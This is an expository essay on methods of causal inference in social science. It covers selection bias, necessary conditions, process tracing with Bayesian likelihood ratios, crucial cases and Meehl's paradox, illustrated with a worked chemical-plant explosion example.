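A researcher who studied only East Asia would have selected on the outcome, fast growth, without meaning to. Growth there averaged 5.2% a year, compared with 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

Some of the scholars meant their theory to apply only after a country had begun to industrialise. Geddes therefore repeated the test on countries at least as advanced as South Korea, and again found no straight-line relationship between repression and growth, though moderate repression might help growth even if severe repression does not. She did not claim to have refuted the theory, because comparing two measurements leaves out everything else that affects growth.

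Her second example was the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that inflation comes under control as competing groups learn that nobody gains from it. His study of Chile ended in 1961, after inflation had fallen from 33% in 1959 to 5% and then risen to 10%. Geddes extended the figures to 1972 and found no evidence that the groups had learned this. She attributed the two years of lower inflation to the policies of one conservative government. Although Hirschman studied only one country, he still selected on the outcome by ending his study when inflation was unusually low.

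The third was Skocpol's theory of revolution. Geddes credited Skocpol with including countries without revolutions, but pointed out that Skocpol had offered no such contrast for her claim that foreign military pressure helps bring on revolutionary crises. To test this claim, Geddes needed countries that already met Skocpol's other conditions, with powerful landlords and villages that ran their own affairs. She found nine in Latin America. She counted a country as threatened if it had lost a war and had also been invaded or lost territory, a more severe threat than France faced before 1789. She allowed 20 years for a revolution to follow.

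| | Revolution | No revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Defeat, with invasion or loss of territory | Bolivia 1952, after a defeat in 1935 | Bolivia (1839, 1883 and 1903), Peru (1839 and 1883), Mexico (1848), Paraguay (1869) |
| No such defeat in the previous 20 years | Mexico 1910, Nicaragua 1979 | All others |

Seven defeats led to no revolution and two revolutions followed no defeat, which leaves Bolivia in 1952 as the only revolution that fits the theory. (Geddes treated Cuba in 1959 as an intermediate case, because its revolution did not involve mass uprisings of the lower classes.)

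The table can also test the weaker claim that threats make revolution more likely. One of the eight defeats led to revolution, a rate of about 12%. Geddes did not count the "all others" cell, but we can estimate it roughly. Nine countries with about 160 years of independence each give 72 periods of 20 years. Two revolutions occurred in the 64 periods without a defeat, a rate of about 3%. The rate after a defeat is four times as high, but with only three revolutions, a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

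### When failures are enough

Geddes anticipated the objection that Mexico and Nicaragua had faced foreign pressure short of military defeat. She answered that any measure loose enough to count that pressure as a threat would add dozens of years with a threat but no revolution.

Dion (2011), in *Evidência e Inferência em Estudos Comparados*, the Portuguese version of a 1998 article, replies that those extra years would be irrelevant if Skocpol meant that a crisis of the state is necessary for revolution. A necessary condition can be present for centuries without a revolution, so only a revolution without such a crisis would refute the claim. Selecting cases by their outcome is therefore the right way to test it. Mexico and Nicaragua do refute the claim as Geddes classifies them, so Dion's defence of Skocpol depends on classifying them differently.

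Dion also calculates how many cases such a test needs. Suppose that there are two hypotheses. If the condition is necessary, it is present in every disaster. If it is not, it is present in some fraction q of disasters. A researcher who finds it in all of n disasters, chosen at random, can apply Bayes' rule:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1/q)ⁿ

If q is one half and the starting odds are even, the first disaster with the condition makes the odds 2 to 1, so the probability that the condition is necessary rises from 50% to 67%. After four such disasters the odds are 16 to 1, or 94%, and after five they are 32 to 1, or 97%, which passes the conventional 95% threshold. Someone who initially gives the claim only a 10% chance needs eight disasters to pass it. A single disaster without the condition reduces the probability to zero, however many disasters with the condition came before.

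The researcher must choose disasters without regard to whether the condition was present. A researcher who finds explosions by searching the archive for "deadline pressure", for example, will find deadline pressure in all of them. Dion suspects a milder version of this problem in Skocpol's book. Skocpol came to the French Revolution through reading about political development in western Europe, a literature that already emphasised crises of the state.

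Whether failures alone can test a theory also depends on which outcome the condition is supposed to be necessary for. The political scientist Richard Lebow studied 13 international crises in which one side had tested another's commitment. He presented deterrence theory as having four necessary conditions for deterring a challenger, such as making the commitment clear and being able to defend it. In eight of the crises, the defender had met all four and deterrence had still failed, which Lebow took as evidence against the theory. Dion objects that this shows only that the conditions are not sufficient. He adds that the other five crises support the theory, because the conditions were missing and deterrence failed. That seems too generous, because Lebow had included only crises. Deterrence had therefore failed in every case, and none of them could have refuted a claim about what success requires.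 A researcher can use failures alone to test what is necessary for failure, but needs cases that stayed safe to test what is necessary for safety.

### Conditions that are present almost everywhere

Dion's small numbers depend heavily on q. Starting from even odds, this is how many disasters in a row must have the condition before the probability that it is necessary reaches 95%:

| Share of disasters with the condition if it is not necessary (q) | Disasters needed |
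|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 70% | 9 |
| 80% | 14 |
| 90% | 28 |
| 99% | 293 |

(The figures for 70%, 80% and 90% differ by one from those Dion printed.) If the claim is only that the condition is present in 95% of disasters, the number needed when q is 90% rises to more than 50.

Dion accepts that a few cases are not enough when the condition would usually be present anyway. But the researcher still has to estimate q. If deadline pressure has nothing to do with explosions, it will be about as common in plants that explode as in plants that do not, so the researcher can estimate q from the plants that did not explode. Suppose that all ten exploded plants had been under pressure. If half the safe plants were too, the likelihood ratio would be about 1,000 in favour of the claim that pressure is necessary. If nine in ten safe plants were under pressure, the ratio would be less than 3. Safe plants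 cannot refute the claim, but researchers need them to judge how strongly the exploded plants support it.

Geddes's point about the dozens of threatened years applies here too. If we broaden "threat" to cover Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979, the theory still fits, but nearly every country is then threatened much of the time, so finding a threat before each revolution means very little. Dion warns against stretching definitions in this way.

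Negative cases do not solve the problem completely, as Dion shows with American presidential elections. Graduation ceremonies come before every election, but they also take place in years without one, so a comparison with those years correctly rules them out as a cause. The same comparison wrongly rules out oxygen, which is necessary. It also fails to rule out election-night television programmes, which appear when there is an election and almost never otherwise, but do not cause elections. Dion advises defining the condition precisely and choosing disasters that differ in as many other ways as possible.

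A condition that is trivial in this sense can still be useful to know about. Every fire in a chemical store needs oxygen, so some plants keep flammable liquids under nitrogen. But if an inspector wants to know which of 100 plants is most likely to burn, it doesn't help to know that they all contain air.

### Tracing what happened inside a case

In a 2004 chapter, Collier, Mahoney and Seawright argued that methodologists' warnings about selection bias were overstated for research that traces processes within cases. According to Mahoney and Terrie, the main reason is that the statistical warning is about estimating an average effect, which researchers who trace processes are not trying to do.

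Suppose the investigator finds a manager's order to skip a pressure test, a log showing that the night shift skipped it, and a burst pipe at the joint the test would have checked. This is good evidence about why that plant exploded, and it would be just as good if half the industry skipped the same test. But the investigator can't tell from it how much danger a skipped test adds at other plants, so the warning applies again if the report recommends a rule for all of them.

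Collier and Mahoney had been more cautious in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), arguing that researchers who study a few cases have reason to worry about selection bias even if they do not care whether their findings generalise. The worry seems justified, because people judge which details of a case are unusual by comparing it with other cases they know. An investigator who has read only about explosions may mistake a routine skipped test for an extraordinary lapse.

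Geddes thought that studies of failures were ideal for working out how an event came about and for suggesting causes. She objected to using the same cases to test the resulting theory.

### Which negative cases to look for

A negative case is one in which the event could have happened but did not. Without the requirement that it could have happened, almost everything would count as a negative case. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise researchers to leave out cases in which the outcome was impossible. The United States had no social revolution in 1900, but few scholars would think we can learn much from this about what causes revolutions.

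Irrelevant cases can make a harmless condition look dangerous. Suppose the investigator adds 900 flower shops to the industry of 100 plants where deadline pressure made no difference. None of the shops was under pressure, and none exploded. The explosion rate without pressure falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 910, and pressure now seems to make an explosion about 90 times more likely.

Someone has to decide what was possible, and a researcher who uses the theory under test to decide can throw out every awkward case. It is safer to use something that both sides accept, such as whether a site stores enough flammable material to explode, and to settle the list before finding out which sites had the suspected cause. Geddes adds that the sample need not be random, as long as the rule for choosing cases has nothing to do with the outcome. Even a complete list can fail this test. If the states that rejected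 some military innovation in the sixteenth century lost their wars and disappeared, every state on a list from the eighteenth century will have the innovation, and nobody will be able to see that it mattered. (Databases of AI incidents have a different gap, since they record failures and leave out uses that went well.)

Researchers also disagree about which negative cases deserve close study. The usual advice for combining yes-or-no tables with process tracing is to study a negative case if it contradicts the theory or closely resembles a case where the event occurred. Mikkelsen (2017), in *Negative Case Selection*, argues for studying negative cases more widely.

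Near misses can supply some of the negative cases, if somebody reported them. When a plant leaks gas and the gas does not ignite, an explosion was almost certainly possible. Suppose 40 of the 100 plants had a serious leak. Ten of these leaks led to explosions and 30 were near misses. A gas alarm was working at two of the plants that exploded and at 24 of the 30 that had near misses. So 2 of the 26 leaks with a working alarm ended in an explosion (8%), compared with 8 of the 14 without one (57%). The investigator could not have calculated either rate from the explosions alone.

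These figures concern what turns a leak into an explosion. They do not show what causes leaks, because all 40 plants had a leak. To find out whether deadline pressure makes leaks more likely, the investigator also has to visit the 60 plants where nothing leaked.

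## What can evidence from inside one case show?

An investigator with only one explosion to study can still test explanations of it, because different explanations imply different things about the hours and weeks beforehand. This method is called process tracing, and the evidence may be a log entry, a witness's statement or the order in which two alarms sounded.

Suppose a pipe joint at a chemical plant burst one night, and the escaping gas exploded. An investigator considers two explanations. One is that the night shift skipped the pressure test that should follow a repair, so nobody noticed that the joint was badly fitted. The other is that the shift did the test and the joint was sound, but a relief valve stuck closed and the pressure rose until the joint burst.

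### Van Evera's four tests

Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguished four tests by how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it. A *straw in the wind* slightly favours one explanation. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to survive, but passing proves little. A *smoking gun*, such as a suspect being found with a recently fired gun, strongly supports an explanation, but its absence weakens the explanation only a little, because most murderers are not caught that way. A *doubly decisive* test confirms one explanation and eliminates the other.

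We can describe each test with two probabilities, the chance of finding the clue if the first explanation is true and the chance of finding it if the second is true. If the investigator finds the clue, the likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. If the investigator looks for the clue and doesn't find it, the ratio is (1 − first) / (1 − second). The figures here are invented.

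| Test | Clue | If the shift skipped the test | If the valve stuck | Ratio if found | Ratio if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The plant was late with an order | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | There is no printed slip from the testing machine | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | The supervisor texted a colleague that the test could wait | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
| Doubly decisive | Camera footage shows nobody near the joint all night | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

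If the investigator did find a slip from that night, the odds that the test was skipped would fall by a factor of ten. The absence of a text message would hardly change those odds, because few supervisors would put such a thing in writing. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* borrows an everyday example of when finding nothing is informative. If we feel in a pocket for change and find none, that is strong evidence that there is none, because such a search rarely misses a coin.

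The boundaries between the tests are loose. Mahoney notes that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is considerable doubt about them, and according to BetterEvaluation, a resource for professional evaluators, doubly decisive evidence is rarely available. *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* treats the tests as zones in a continuous space. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the names, since evidence differs in degree and the names suggest that it differs in kind. They cite a published illustration of a smoking gun in which the two probabilities were 20% and 5%. That ratio of only 4 would raise a probability of 50% to 80%.

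### The accident worked through

The plant's camera was broken, so the investigator has no doubly decisive clue. The investigator does find the other three clues in the table and a fourth, which is that the relief valve is stuck closed. The stuck-valve explanation implies this, but the heat of a fire can also jam a valve that was working beforehand.

| Clue | If the shift skipped the test | If the valve stuck | Ratio |
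|---|---|---|---|
| Late order | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
| No slip | 95% | 50% | 1.9 |
| Text message | 20% | 1% | 20 |
| Valve found stuck | 30% | 90% | 1/3 |

If the clues are independent of one another under each explanation, Bayes' rule allows the investigator to multiply the ratios:

1.5 × 1.9 × 20 × 1/3 = 19

The investigator started from even odds, and the odds that the shift skipped the test are now 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. The increase comes from the text message. Without it, the odds would be 0.95 to 1, or nearly even.

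The supervisor's lawyer proposes different figures for the same four clues. He says that the plant was often late with orders and that slips went missing most nights. He adds that the supervisor may have been writing about a different joint, and that fires seldom jam this type of valve.

| Clue | If the shift skipped the test | If the valve stuck | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late order | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
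| No slip | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Text message | 20% | 4% | 5 |
| Valve found stuck | 15% | 90% | 1/6 |

Now the product is 1.2, and the probability of a skipped test is 55%. None of the lawyer's figures is absurd, and he changed no ratio by more than a factor of four, but his changes all lower the odds, together by a factor of 16.

The starting odds also matter. If skipped tests are rare at this plant, and the odds therefore start at 1 to 4, the investigator's figures give a probability of 83% and the lawyer's give 23%.

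### When two clues share a source

Suppose that instead of the late order, the investigator finds a note in the morning shift's log that nobody had done the test. She thinks such a note, taken alone, has a probability of 30% if the shift skipped the test and 3% if the valve stuck, a ratio of 10. Multiplying as before gives odds of about 127 to 1.

Then she learns that the operator who wrote the entry had seen the supervisor's text and was repeating it. If the supervisor was writing about a different joint, both clues are wrong together. The correct rule for two clues is

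P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | E₁ and H),

so she must ask how probable the log entry is given that the text exists. She settles on 60% under one explanation and 50% under the other. The entry's ratio drops from 10 to 1.2, and the odds from 127 to 1 to about 15 to 1. On the lawyer's figures for the other three clues, counting the entry as independent would give 91%, and counting it properly gives 55%.

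Seeing one clue should make a related clue less surprising, whichever one influenced the other. In an example from Fairfield and Charman, an informant tells a researcher a story in December that a newspaper had printed in May. The interview cannot have affected the article, but the informant may have read it, so a researcher who has heard the story should be less surprised to find the article. Fairfield and Charman recommend treating similar statements from similar sources as a single clue, but they admit that there may be too many dependencies among clues to track them all. The product of many ratios therefore deserves suspicion, especially if most of the clues come from people who talk to each other.

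### Fairfield and Charman's method

Fairfield, a political scientist, and Charman, a physicist, apply this arithmetic to a real political case in their paper. Their first rule is to compare an explanation with specific rivals, never simply with its own negation. Suppose police find a suspect's glove at the scene of a murder. This would be fairly likely if the killer was a bitter ex-spouse who wanted to frame the suspect, but very unlikely if the killer was a stranger. We therefore can't say how likely the glove would be if the suspect were innocent until we specify an alternative explanation.

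They also want the rivals to be mutually exclusive, and tell researchers who think of a new one to start again. In the accident, for example, the shift may have skipped the test and the valve may also have stuck, with a weak joint giving way under a pressure that a sound one would have survived. This third explanation makes every clue at least as probable as the skipped test alone does, and makes one of them, the stuck valve, three times as probable. If the investigator considers a double fault a tenth as likely beforehand as either single fault, her figures now give 74% for the skipped test alone, 22% for both faults and 4% for the valve alone. She got 95% for the skipped test earlier because she had left out the double fault.

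Collier (2019), in *2019 Addendum*, makes the related point that rival explanations are often compatible, and credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with working out how. Fairfield and Charman propose writing each mixture of causes as a separate hypothesis, such as "mostly the first cause" or "both about equally". This works in principle, but someone has to decide how much the first cause must contribute to count as "mostly".

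For testimony, they treat the fact that a particular source made a statement as the evidence, and leave open whether the statement is true. Suppose a president's adviser says a pension reform passed because the president won over the public. If the real reason was that the president's chief of staff bribed members of congress, the adviser might well tell the same story. The story's weight as evidence depends on how likely this adviser would be to tell it in each case. The same question arises with an AI model's reasoning trace, which may not reflect what caused the model's action.

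They measure the weight of evidence in decibels, as engineers do with sound:

weight = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

A ratio of 10 is 10 decibels and a ratio of 1,000 is 30. Multiplying ratios is equivalent to adding their weights in decibels, so the four clues in the investigator's first table total 1.8 + 2.8 + 13.0 − 4.8 = 12.8 decibels. Fairfield and Charman suggest about 30 decibels for evidence that strongly favours one explanation, which is roughly the difference in loudness between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

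Their case is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy benefiting the rich. The right-wing opposition had long defended the subsidy but gave way. Fairfield argued that it did so because its presidential candidate had blamed the government for inequality during the campaign, and the president publicly challenged him to prove that he meant it. One rival explanation is that Chile's stable party system encourages compromise. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less money in the subsidised assets by then and no longer cared much about keeping the subsidy.

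The first clue is that members of the governing coalition told Fairfield they had considered abolishing the subsidy during several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. The party system had not changed in the meantime, so if it produced the compromise in 2005, it should have done so earlier. Fairfield and Charman give this clue 30 decibels against the party-system explanation. Against the explanation based on the supporters' assets they give it only 3, because a gradual decline in those assets would also fit resistance followed by surrender. The second clue is that a finance official and the former president both said that the exchange over inequality had forced the opposition's hand. Fairfield and Charman treat this as one clue, since the two men would have discussed the matter, and give it 10 decibels against each rival. (The full analysis has six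 clues and a third rival.)

Together, the two clues make Fairfield's explanation 10,000 times more credible relative to the party-system explanation, but only 20 times more credible relative to the asset explanation. The first figure seems too high. If there was even a 1% chance that government politicians would exaggerate their opponents' past resistance, the first clue could not favor Fairfield's explanation by more than a factor of 100 (20 decibels). Correcting this would hardly affect the conclusion, because the asset explanation is the closer rival.

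Fairfield and Charman largely accept the usual objection to the method, that the probabilities are the analyst's own. They think giving a range of probabilities only moves the arbitrariness to the ends of the range. They add that a day or two of training isn't enough to use the method well. Their analysis of this one reform was also longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well.

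They reply that the numbers help people see where they disagree. Researchers can also publish the likelihood ratios and let readers choose their own starting odds, or repeat the analysis with several sets of figures. Fairfield and Charman tried several sets for Chile and found that readers would remain unconvinced only if they started out extremely sceptical or considered the evidence far weaker than Fairfield and Charman do. In *Understanding Bayesianism*, Bennett, Charman and Fairfield (2022) answer later critics and take a much more favourable view of what the method can do for qualitative research.

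The defence is sound, but it gives the numbers a limited role. They are unnecessary when every clue supports the same answer, and when clues conflict, as they did at the plant, small changes in the figures can reverse the answer. The investigator and the lawyer can still use the numbers to see that they disagree most about one text message, and then find out which other joints were due for testing that night.

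### Explanations fitted after the event

Explanations devised after the event are as much a problem inside one case as across several. Suppose an engineer who favours the stuck valve hears about the text message and revises the theory to say that the valve stuck and the supervisor was writing about a different joint. The revised theory gives a text saying that the test could wait a probability of 20%, the same as the skipped-test explanation does, so the smoking gun no longer counts against the valve.

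Bayes' rule does penalize this kind of revision. The revised theory is only one version of the original, so the engineer has to estimate how likely it was, before anyone saw the text, that the supervisor would have another test to postpone that night. If the estimate is 5%, the revision multiplies the probability of the text by 20 but divides the theory's starting odds by 20, so the engineer gains nothing.

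In practice the engineer chooses the 5% after reading the text, and may be tempted to choose 50%. TASO's briefing, following the political scientists Andrew Bennett and Jeffrey Checkel, recommends working out what else a changed explanation implies and checking that too, which matters more the more the explanation has changed. For example, if the supervisor was postponing a different test, the maintenance schedule should list one. This helps only if there is evidence nobody has looked at yet, and after an explosion there may be very little.

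### Crucial cases

Some cases test a theory much harder than others. The political scientist Harry Eckstein argued in 1975 that a single case could even be *crucial*, meaning that a theory had to fit it closely to remain credible. Gerring's *Techniques for Choosing Cases* describes the weaker version that researchers now mostly use, which has two forms. A theory gains most support when the outcome it implied occurs in a *least-likely* case, where everything else pointed to a different outcome. It loses most support when that outcome does not occur in a *most-likely* case, where everything favoured it.

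The classic example is a test of Einstein's theory, which implied that the sun's gravity would bend starlight by a specific amount. Astronomers observed this bending during the solar eclipse of 1919, and no other theory had predicted it. In terms of likelihood ratios, the result was probable if Einstein was right and very improbable otherwise. Gerring adds that the test also relied on accurate measurement, on light behaving the same way everywhere, and on the theory being plausible for other reasons.

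An example from social science is Lily Tsai's study of Li Settlement, a village in China. She theorized that villages with strong religious or family ties have better local government. Li Settlement had such ties but was poor and isolated, with no democratic institutions and no pressure from higher officials to govern well. Yet it had paved roads with drainage ditches, which are rare in rural China. The argument is that if close ties could produce good government there, they should do so in easier conditions. The political scientist Jack Levy calls this the "Sinatra inference", after the line about making it anywhere in "New York, New York".

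The strength of the evidence from this village depends on how Tsai chose it. Suppose that one in 20 poor, isolated villages has good roads for reasons unrelated to its social ties, perhaps because a native son grew rich and paid for them. If a researcher picks a village for its poverty and close ties before looking at its roads, someone who rejects the theory would give it only a 5% chance of having good ones. If she searches until she finds a poor village with close ties and good roads, she will find one whether or not the theory is true. Gerring notes that Tsai did not base her conclusions on this village alone.

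Gerring's example of a most-likely case is Arend Lijphart's study of the Netherlands. An older theory held that a country could be politically stable only if its people were fairly alike or its social divisions cut across one another. Dutch social divisions reinforced one another, yet the country was peaceful, so many scholars consider the theory refuted.

Gerring has two doubts about crucial cases. Most theories in social science are too loose to yield predictions like Einstein's, so a single case seldom provides decisive evidence for them. A single case can more easily refute a theory, but only if the theory allows no exceptions, and its defenders may say it was never meant to be that strict. If the theory gives divided countries a 70% chance of serious conflict and its rival gives them 50%, peace in one divided country is 0.6 times as likely under the theory as under its rival (30/50),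 so the case is only a "straw in the wind", or weak evidence against the theory. Coppedge (2007) goes further and argues that political science has no truly crucial cases, because political events have many causes and involve chance.

Even so, it is worth choosing cases on which theories disagree. *Drawing Contingent Generalizations from Case Studies* (Bennett, 2022) applies this to the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa. One theory is that governments and international bodies respond quickly if they have money, equipment, clear authority and few people who can block a decision. The United States had all four and sent substantial help, while the World Health Organization had none and did little. Both results fit the theory, but they hardly test it, because almost nobody would have expected anything else.

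### Clues within cases and patterns across them

In every example so far, someone had to judge how informative a clue was. In *Mixing Methods*, Humphreys and Jacobs (2015) propose a statistical model that combines clues from inside cases with patterns across many cases. The researcher supplies starting estimates of how often the cause has an effect, which cases tend to have the cause, and how informative each type of clue is. The model then revises all these estimates together.

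Suppose that inspectors have records for 200 repaired joints at similar plants. Of the 100 that nobody tested, 20 burst, compared with 5 of the 100 that passed a test. If the two groups are otherwise alike, and skipping a test never prevents a burst, then about 5 of the 20 untested joints that burst would have burst anyway, and the other 15 burst because nobody tested them. So before inspectors look inside a particular plant where an untested joint burst, the odds are 3 to 1 that it burst because nobody tested it.

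The inspectors examine the wreckage of one untested joint and find that it was badly fitted. They expect bad fitting in 80% of the joints that a test would have saved and 20% of the others, a ratio of 4. The odds that a test would have saved this joint therefore rise to 12 to 1, or 92%. If they had found the joint well fitted, the odds would have fallen to 3 to 4, or 43%.

Evidence from individual joints can also change the assumptions behind these figures. On those assumptions, about 13 of the 20 burst joints should have been badly fitted (15 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2). If the inspectors examine all 20 and find only five badly fitted, then either skipped tests mattered less than the rates suggested, perhaps because the untested joints were also older, or bad fitting is a poorer clue than they thought. Humphreys and Jacobs's model would adjust both beliefs, changing the less certain one more. Humphreys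 and Jacobs later explained that their framework treats Van Evera's tests as points on a continuous scale and allows the researcher to be unsure where a clue belongs on it.

The online chapter *Mixing methods* models a cause that works entirely through one intermediate step. For a case with both the cause and the outcome, the initial probability that the cause was responsible was 50%, whether or not the step had occurred. When the researcher knew that the cause had been assigned at random, updating the model with data on many cases changed the probability to 83% if the step had occurred and 53% if it had not. Without that knowledge, checking for the step was essentially useless, even though the cause could not have worked without it. This is a problem for process tracing, because investigators often look for an intermediate step when they don't know why only some cases had the cause.

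Fairfield and Charman object that the model is cumbersome for anyone who only wants the best explanation of one event. The model sorts cases into hidden types by what the cause would have done to them, and these types don't show how the cause works. Their objection is reasonable for a single tax reform, but an inspector responsible for 200 joints needs to know how often a skipped test matters.

### What one case can show about others

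Bennett partly agrees with the critics of case studies who often say that nobody can generalise from a single case, since a case study is a poor way to estimate an average effect. He adds that an average effect, in turn, doesn't establish what caused a particular case. Smoking makes lung cancer more common, but a particular patient's cancer may have had another cause.

A researcher can generalise from a case that is typical of a larger group, but needs to know about the group to tell which cases are typical. Bennett considers it more important to work out the mechanism and then ask where else it could operate. Suppose a voter whose party and opinions all favoured candidate A voted for candidate B, and explains that B is her sister-in-law. The explanation is convincing but applies to almost nobody else. Darwin worked out natural selection from a few species of birds, and the theory applies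 to every living thing, because all of them reproduce, vary and face selection by their surroundings. In both examples, the case shows how the mechanism works, but judging how widely it applies requires outside knowledge of how common the necessary conditions are.

Bennett gives the example of Emily Whitehead, a young leukaemia patient who in 2012 received an experimental treatment that alters a patient's immune cells so that they attack the cancer. Within days she had a fever of 105°F and seemed close to death. A blood test showed that one inflammatory substance was at 1,000 times its normal level. Her doctors gave her an existing drug that blocks it, and she recovered quickly and was still free of cancer seven years later. A table of successes and failures would have recorded only that she survived, but the blood test showed why the treatment was so dangerous and suggested how to make it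 safer for other patients. One physician Bennett quotes thought that research on the treatment would probably have ended if she had died, though a single death would have been a poor reason to abandon it.

When several conditions interact, Bennett recommends sorting cases by their combination of conditions and generalising only within each combination. He illustrates this with governments choosing between isolating the sick and quarantining whole areas. He sorts these cases by whether the disease spreads through the air, whether the health system is strong, and whether people can easily escape a quarantine. These three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, two of which have no cases in his examples. Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone had the same combination during the Ebola epidemic, but only Liberia attempted a quarantine. A finding about one country may therefore not hold for its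 neighbours, even if they share the same combination.

He also warns against selecting cases by their outcome. The bestseller *In Search of Excellence* (1982) drew its lessons from high-performing companies, and within a few years most of those companies were doing no better than average.

Suppose further evidence establishes that the joint at the chemical plant burst because the night shift had not tested it. This would show that a skipped test can cause an explosion, and it would give every plant with the same type of joint a reason to check its own. If the supervisor postponed the test because he was behind on an order, the same thing could happen wherever managers reward speed, but it will seldom happen again if he postponed it because his daughter had just gone into labour.

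## How strong are statistical tests, especially when the event is rare?

An investigator who has explained one explosion must still measure many plants to find out how much danger a skipped test adds elsewhere. She can then use statistics to estimate the size of the effect, measure how uncertain that estimate is, and allow for any other causes she has recorded.

The caterer's telephone calls show how this works. Of the guests who ate oysters 30% fell ill, compared with 10% of the others, so the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. With a different set of guests, luck alone would have made the gap somewhat larger or smaller. The standard error measures this variation:

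√(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.1 × 0.9/100) ≈ 0.055, or 5.5 points.

An estimate falls within about two standard errors of the true value 95% of the time, so the caterer can report a range of roughly 9 to 31 points, called a 95% confidence interval.

Now suppose that he had also asked the guests their ages.

| | Ate oysters | Did not eat oysters |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 or over | 28 ill of 70 (40%) | 4 ill of 10 (40%) |
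| Under 60 | 2 ill of 30 (7%) | 6 ill of 90 (7%) |

The totals are the same as before, but among guests of similar age the oysters make no difference. Older guests fell ill more often, and most of the people who ate oysters were old. Regression, the standard tool of quantitative social science, makes this kind of adjustment for several factors at once. It fits an equation such as

illness = a + b × oysters + c × age + error,

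where b is the estimated effect of oysters among guests of the same age. The caterer can adjust only for what he thought to ask. If he never asked who sat near the guest with the stomach virus, no equation will tell him whether that mattered.

### One logic of inference

*Designing Social Inquiry* (King, Keohane and Verba, 1994) makes the best-known case for applying statistical standards to all social research. It argues that quantitative and qualitative research differ only in style and technique, and that good work of both kinds follows the same logic. It says researchers should aim to infer something beyond the facts they collect, use methods that others can inspect, and report how uncertain their conclusions are. According to the book, researchers who leave out the uncertainty are claiming either to know everything perfectly or to have no idea how reliable their results are.

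They do not claim that numbers are always better. One study they treat as a model is Lisa Martin's work on economic sanctions. She analysed 99 attempts statistically, found some of the results ambiguous, and then examined six cases in detail. They also think the rules of inference help most when data are scarce and measurements poor, because with plentiful, clear data even a flawed method may give roughly the right answer.

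The political scientist Henry Brady compares the book to a sermon. In *Doing Good and Doing Better*, he agrees with much of its advice and would use it in the classroom, but objects to its unspoken assumption that anyone with few cases is handicapped. He says quantitative researchers may be handicapped too if they force their subject into crude measurements or pool cases that have little in common. He also argues that a sound estimate of an effect can be a poor explanation. For example, a doctor might show by experiment that a diet of peyote, hemp, beans and carrots increases psychedelic experiences. The doctor could correctly report that eating plants causes these experiences, but that wouldn't explain which plants were responsible.

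In *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006) distinguish two kinds of evidence. A data-set observation is a row in a table, with one case's score on every variable. A causal-process observation is a clue of the kind used in process tracing, such as the supervisor's text message at the chemical plant. They argue that regression needs many comparable cases and a correct equation, and that researchers seldom have both. There have been only about a dozen social revolutions, for instance. More cases reduce the effect of chance but don't correct for a cause missing from the equation.

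One of their examples is childbed fever, which killed many women in nineteenth-century maternity wards. Between 1839 and 1847, the death rate in the Vienna General Hospital's first clinic, where medical students trained, was more than two and a half times that in the second, where midwives trained. Nobody could explain the difference until a student's knife pricked a doctor during an autopsy and the doctor died of what looked like the same disease. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis realised that students were carrying something from the corpses to the mothers. In May 1847 he made everyone disinfect their hands, and deaths in the first clinic fell to the level of the second.

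The political scientist Nathaniel Beck objected that such clues may explain a single event but cannot support general conclusions. The Vienna case only partly answers this objection. The doctor's death suggested a general cause, but the fall in the death rate confirmed it. Without the difference between the clinics, his death would have seemed an isolated accident.

### Meehl's paradox

A statistical test in social science usually checks whether the data are compatible with no effect. If such data would be very unlikely without an effect, conventionally less than 5% likely, the researcher calls the result statistically significant and counts it in favour of the theory. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought this was often a very weak test. In *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* (1967), he compared it with practice in physics, where a theory usually predicts a particular number. Better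 instruments narrow the range of results that count as a match, so the theory becomes harder to confirm by luck. A psychological theory usually predicts only that one group will score higher than another, and better data make that easier to confirm.

Almost everything in social data is slightly correlated with almost everything else. People's income, health, height and taste in music are all related to their age and upbringing, and therefore to each other. The hypothesis of no effect at all is therefore almost always false to begin with, and a large enough study will reject it. *A statistical case for qualified scientific optimism* makes a similar point about research in general, and adds that no finite amount of data can distinguish an effect of zero from a very small one.

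A worthless theory would predict the direction of a correlation no better than a coin toss. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and we can assume the background correlation is 0.05 in one direction or the other, too small to matter for most purposes. The theory counts as successful if the study finds a statistically significant correlation in the predicted direction.

| People in the study | Chance that the worthless theory succeeds |
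|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 50% |

With 10,000 people the study is almost certain to find a significant correlation, and the theory has guessed its direction correctly half the time. A true theory would succeed nearly every time, so the likelihood ratio is only about 2. In the study of 100 people, a true theory that implied a correlation of 0.3 would succeed about 86% of the time, so its success would have a likelihood ratio of more than 20. The smaller study gives the stronger evidence. (The author of the blog post *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) admits to having missed this point for years, although Meehl put it in italics in his first paragraph.)

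Random assignment removes most of the problem, because people's upbringing cannot affect which group they join. But Meehl (1990) pointed out that the problem returns when experimenters ask whether a treatment works differently for different kinds of people, since nobody assigned those differences at random.

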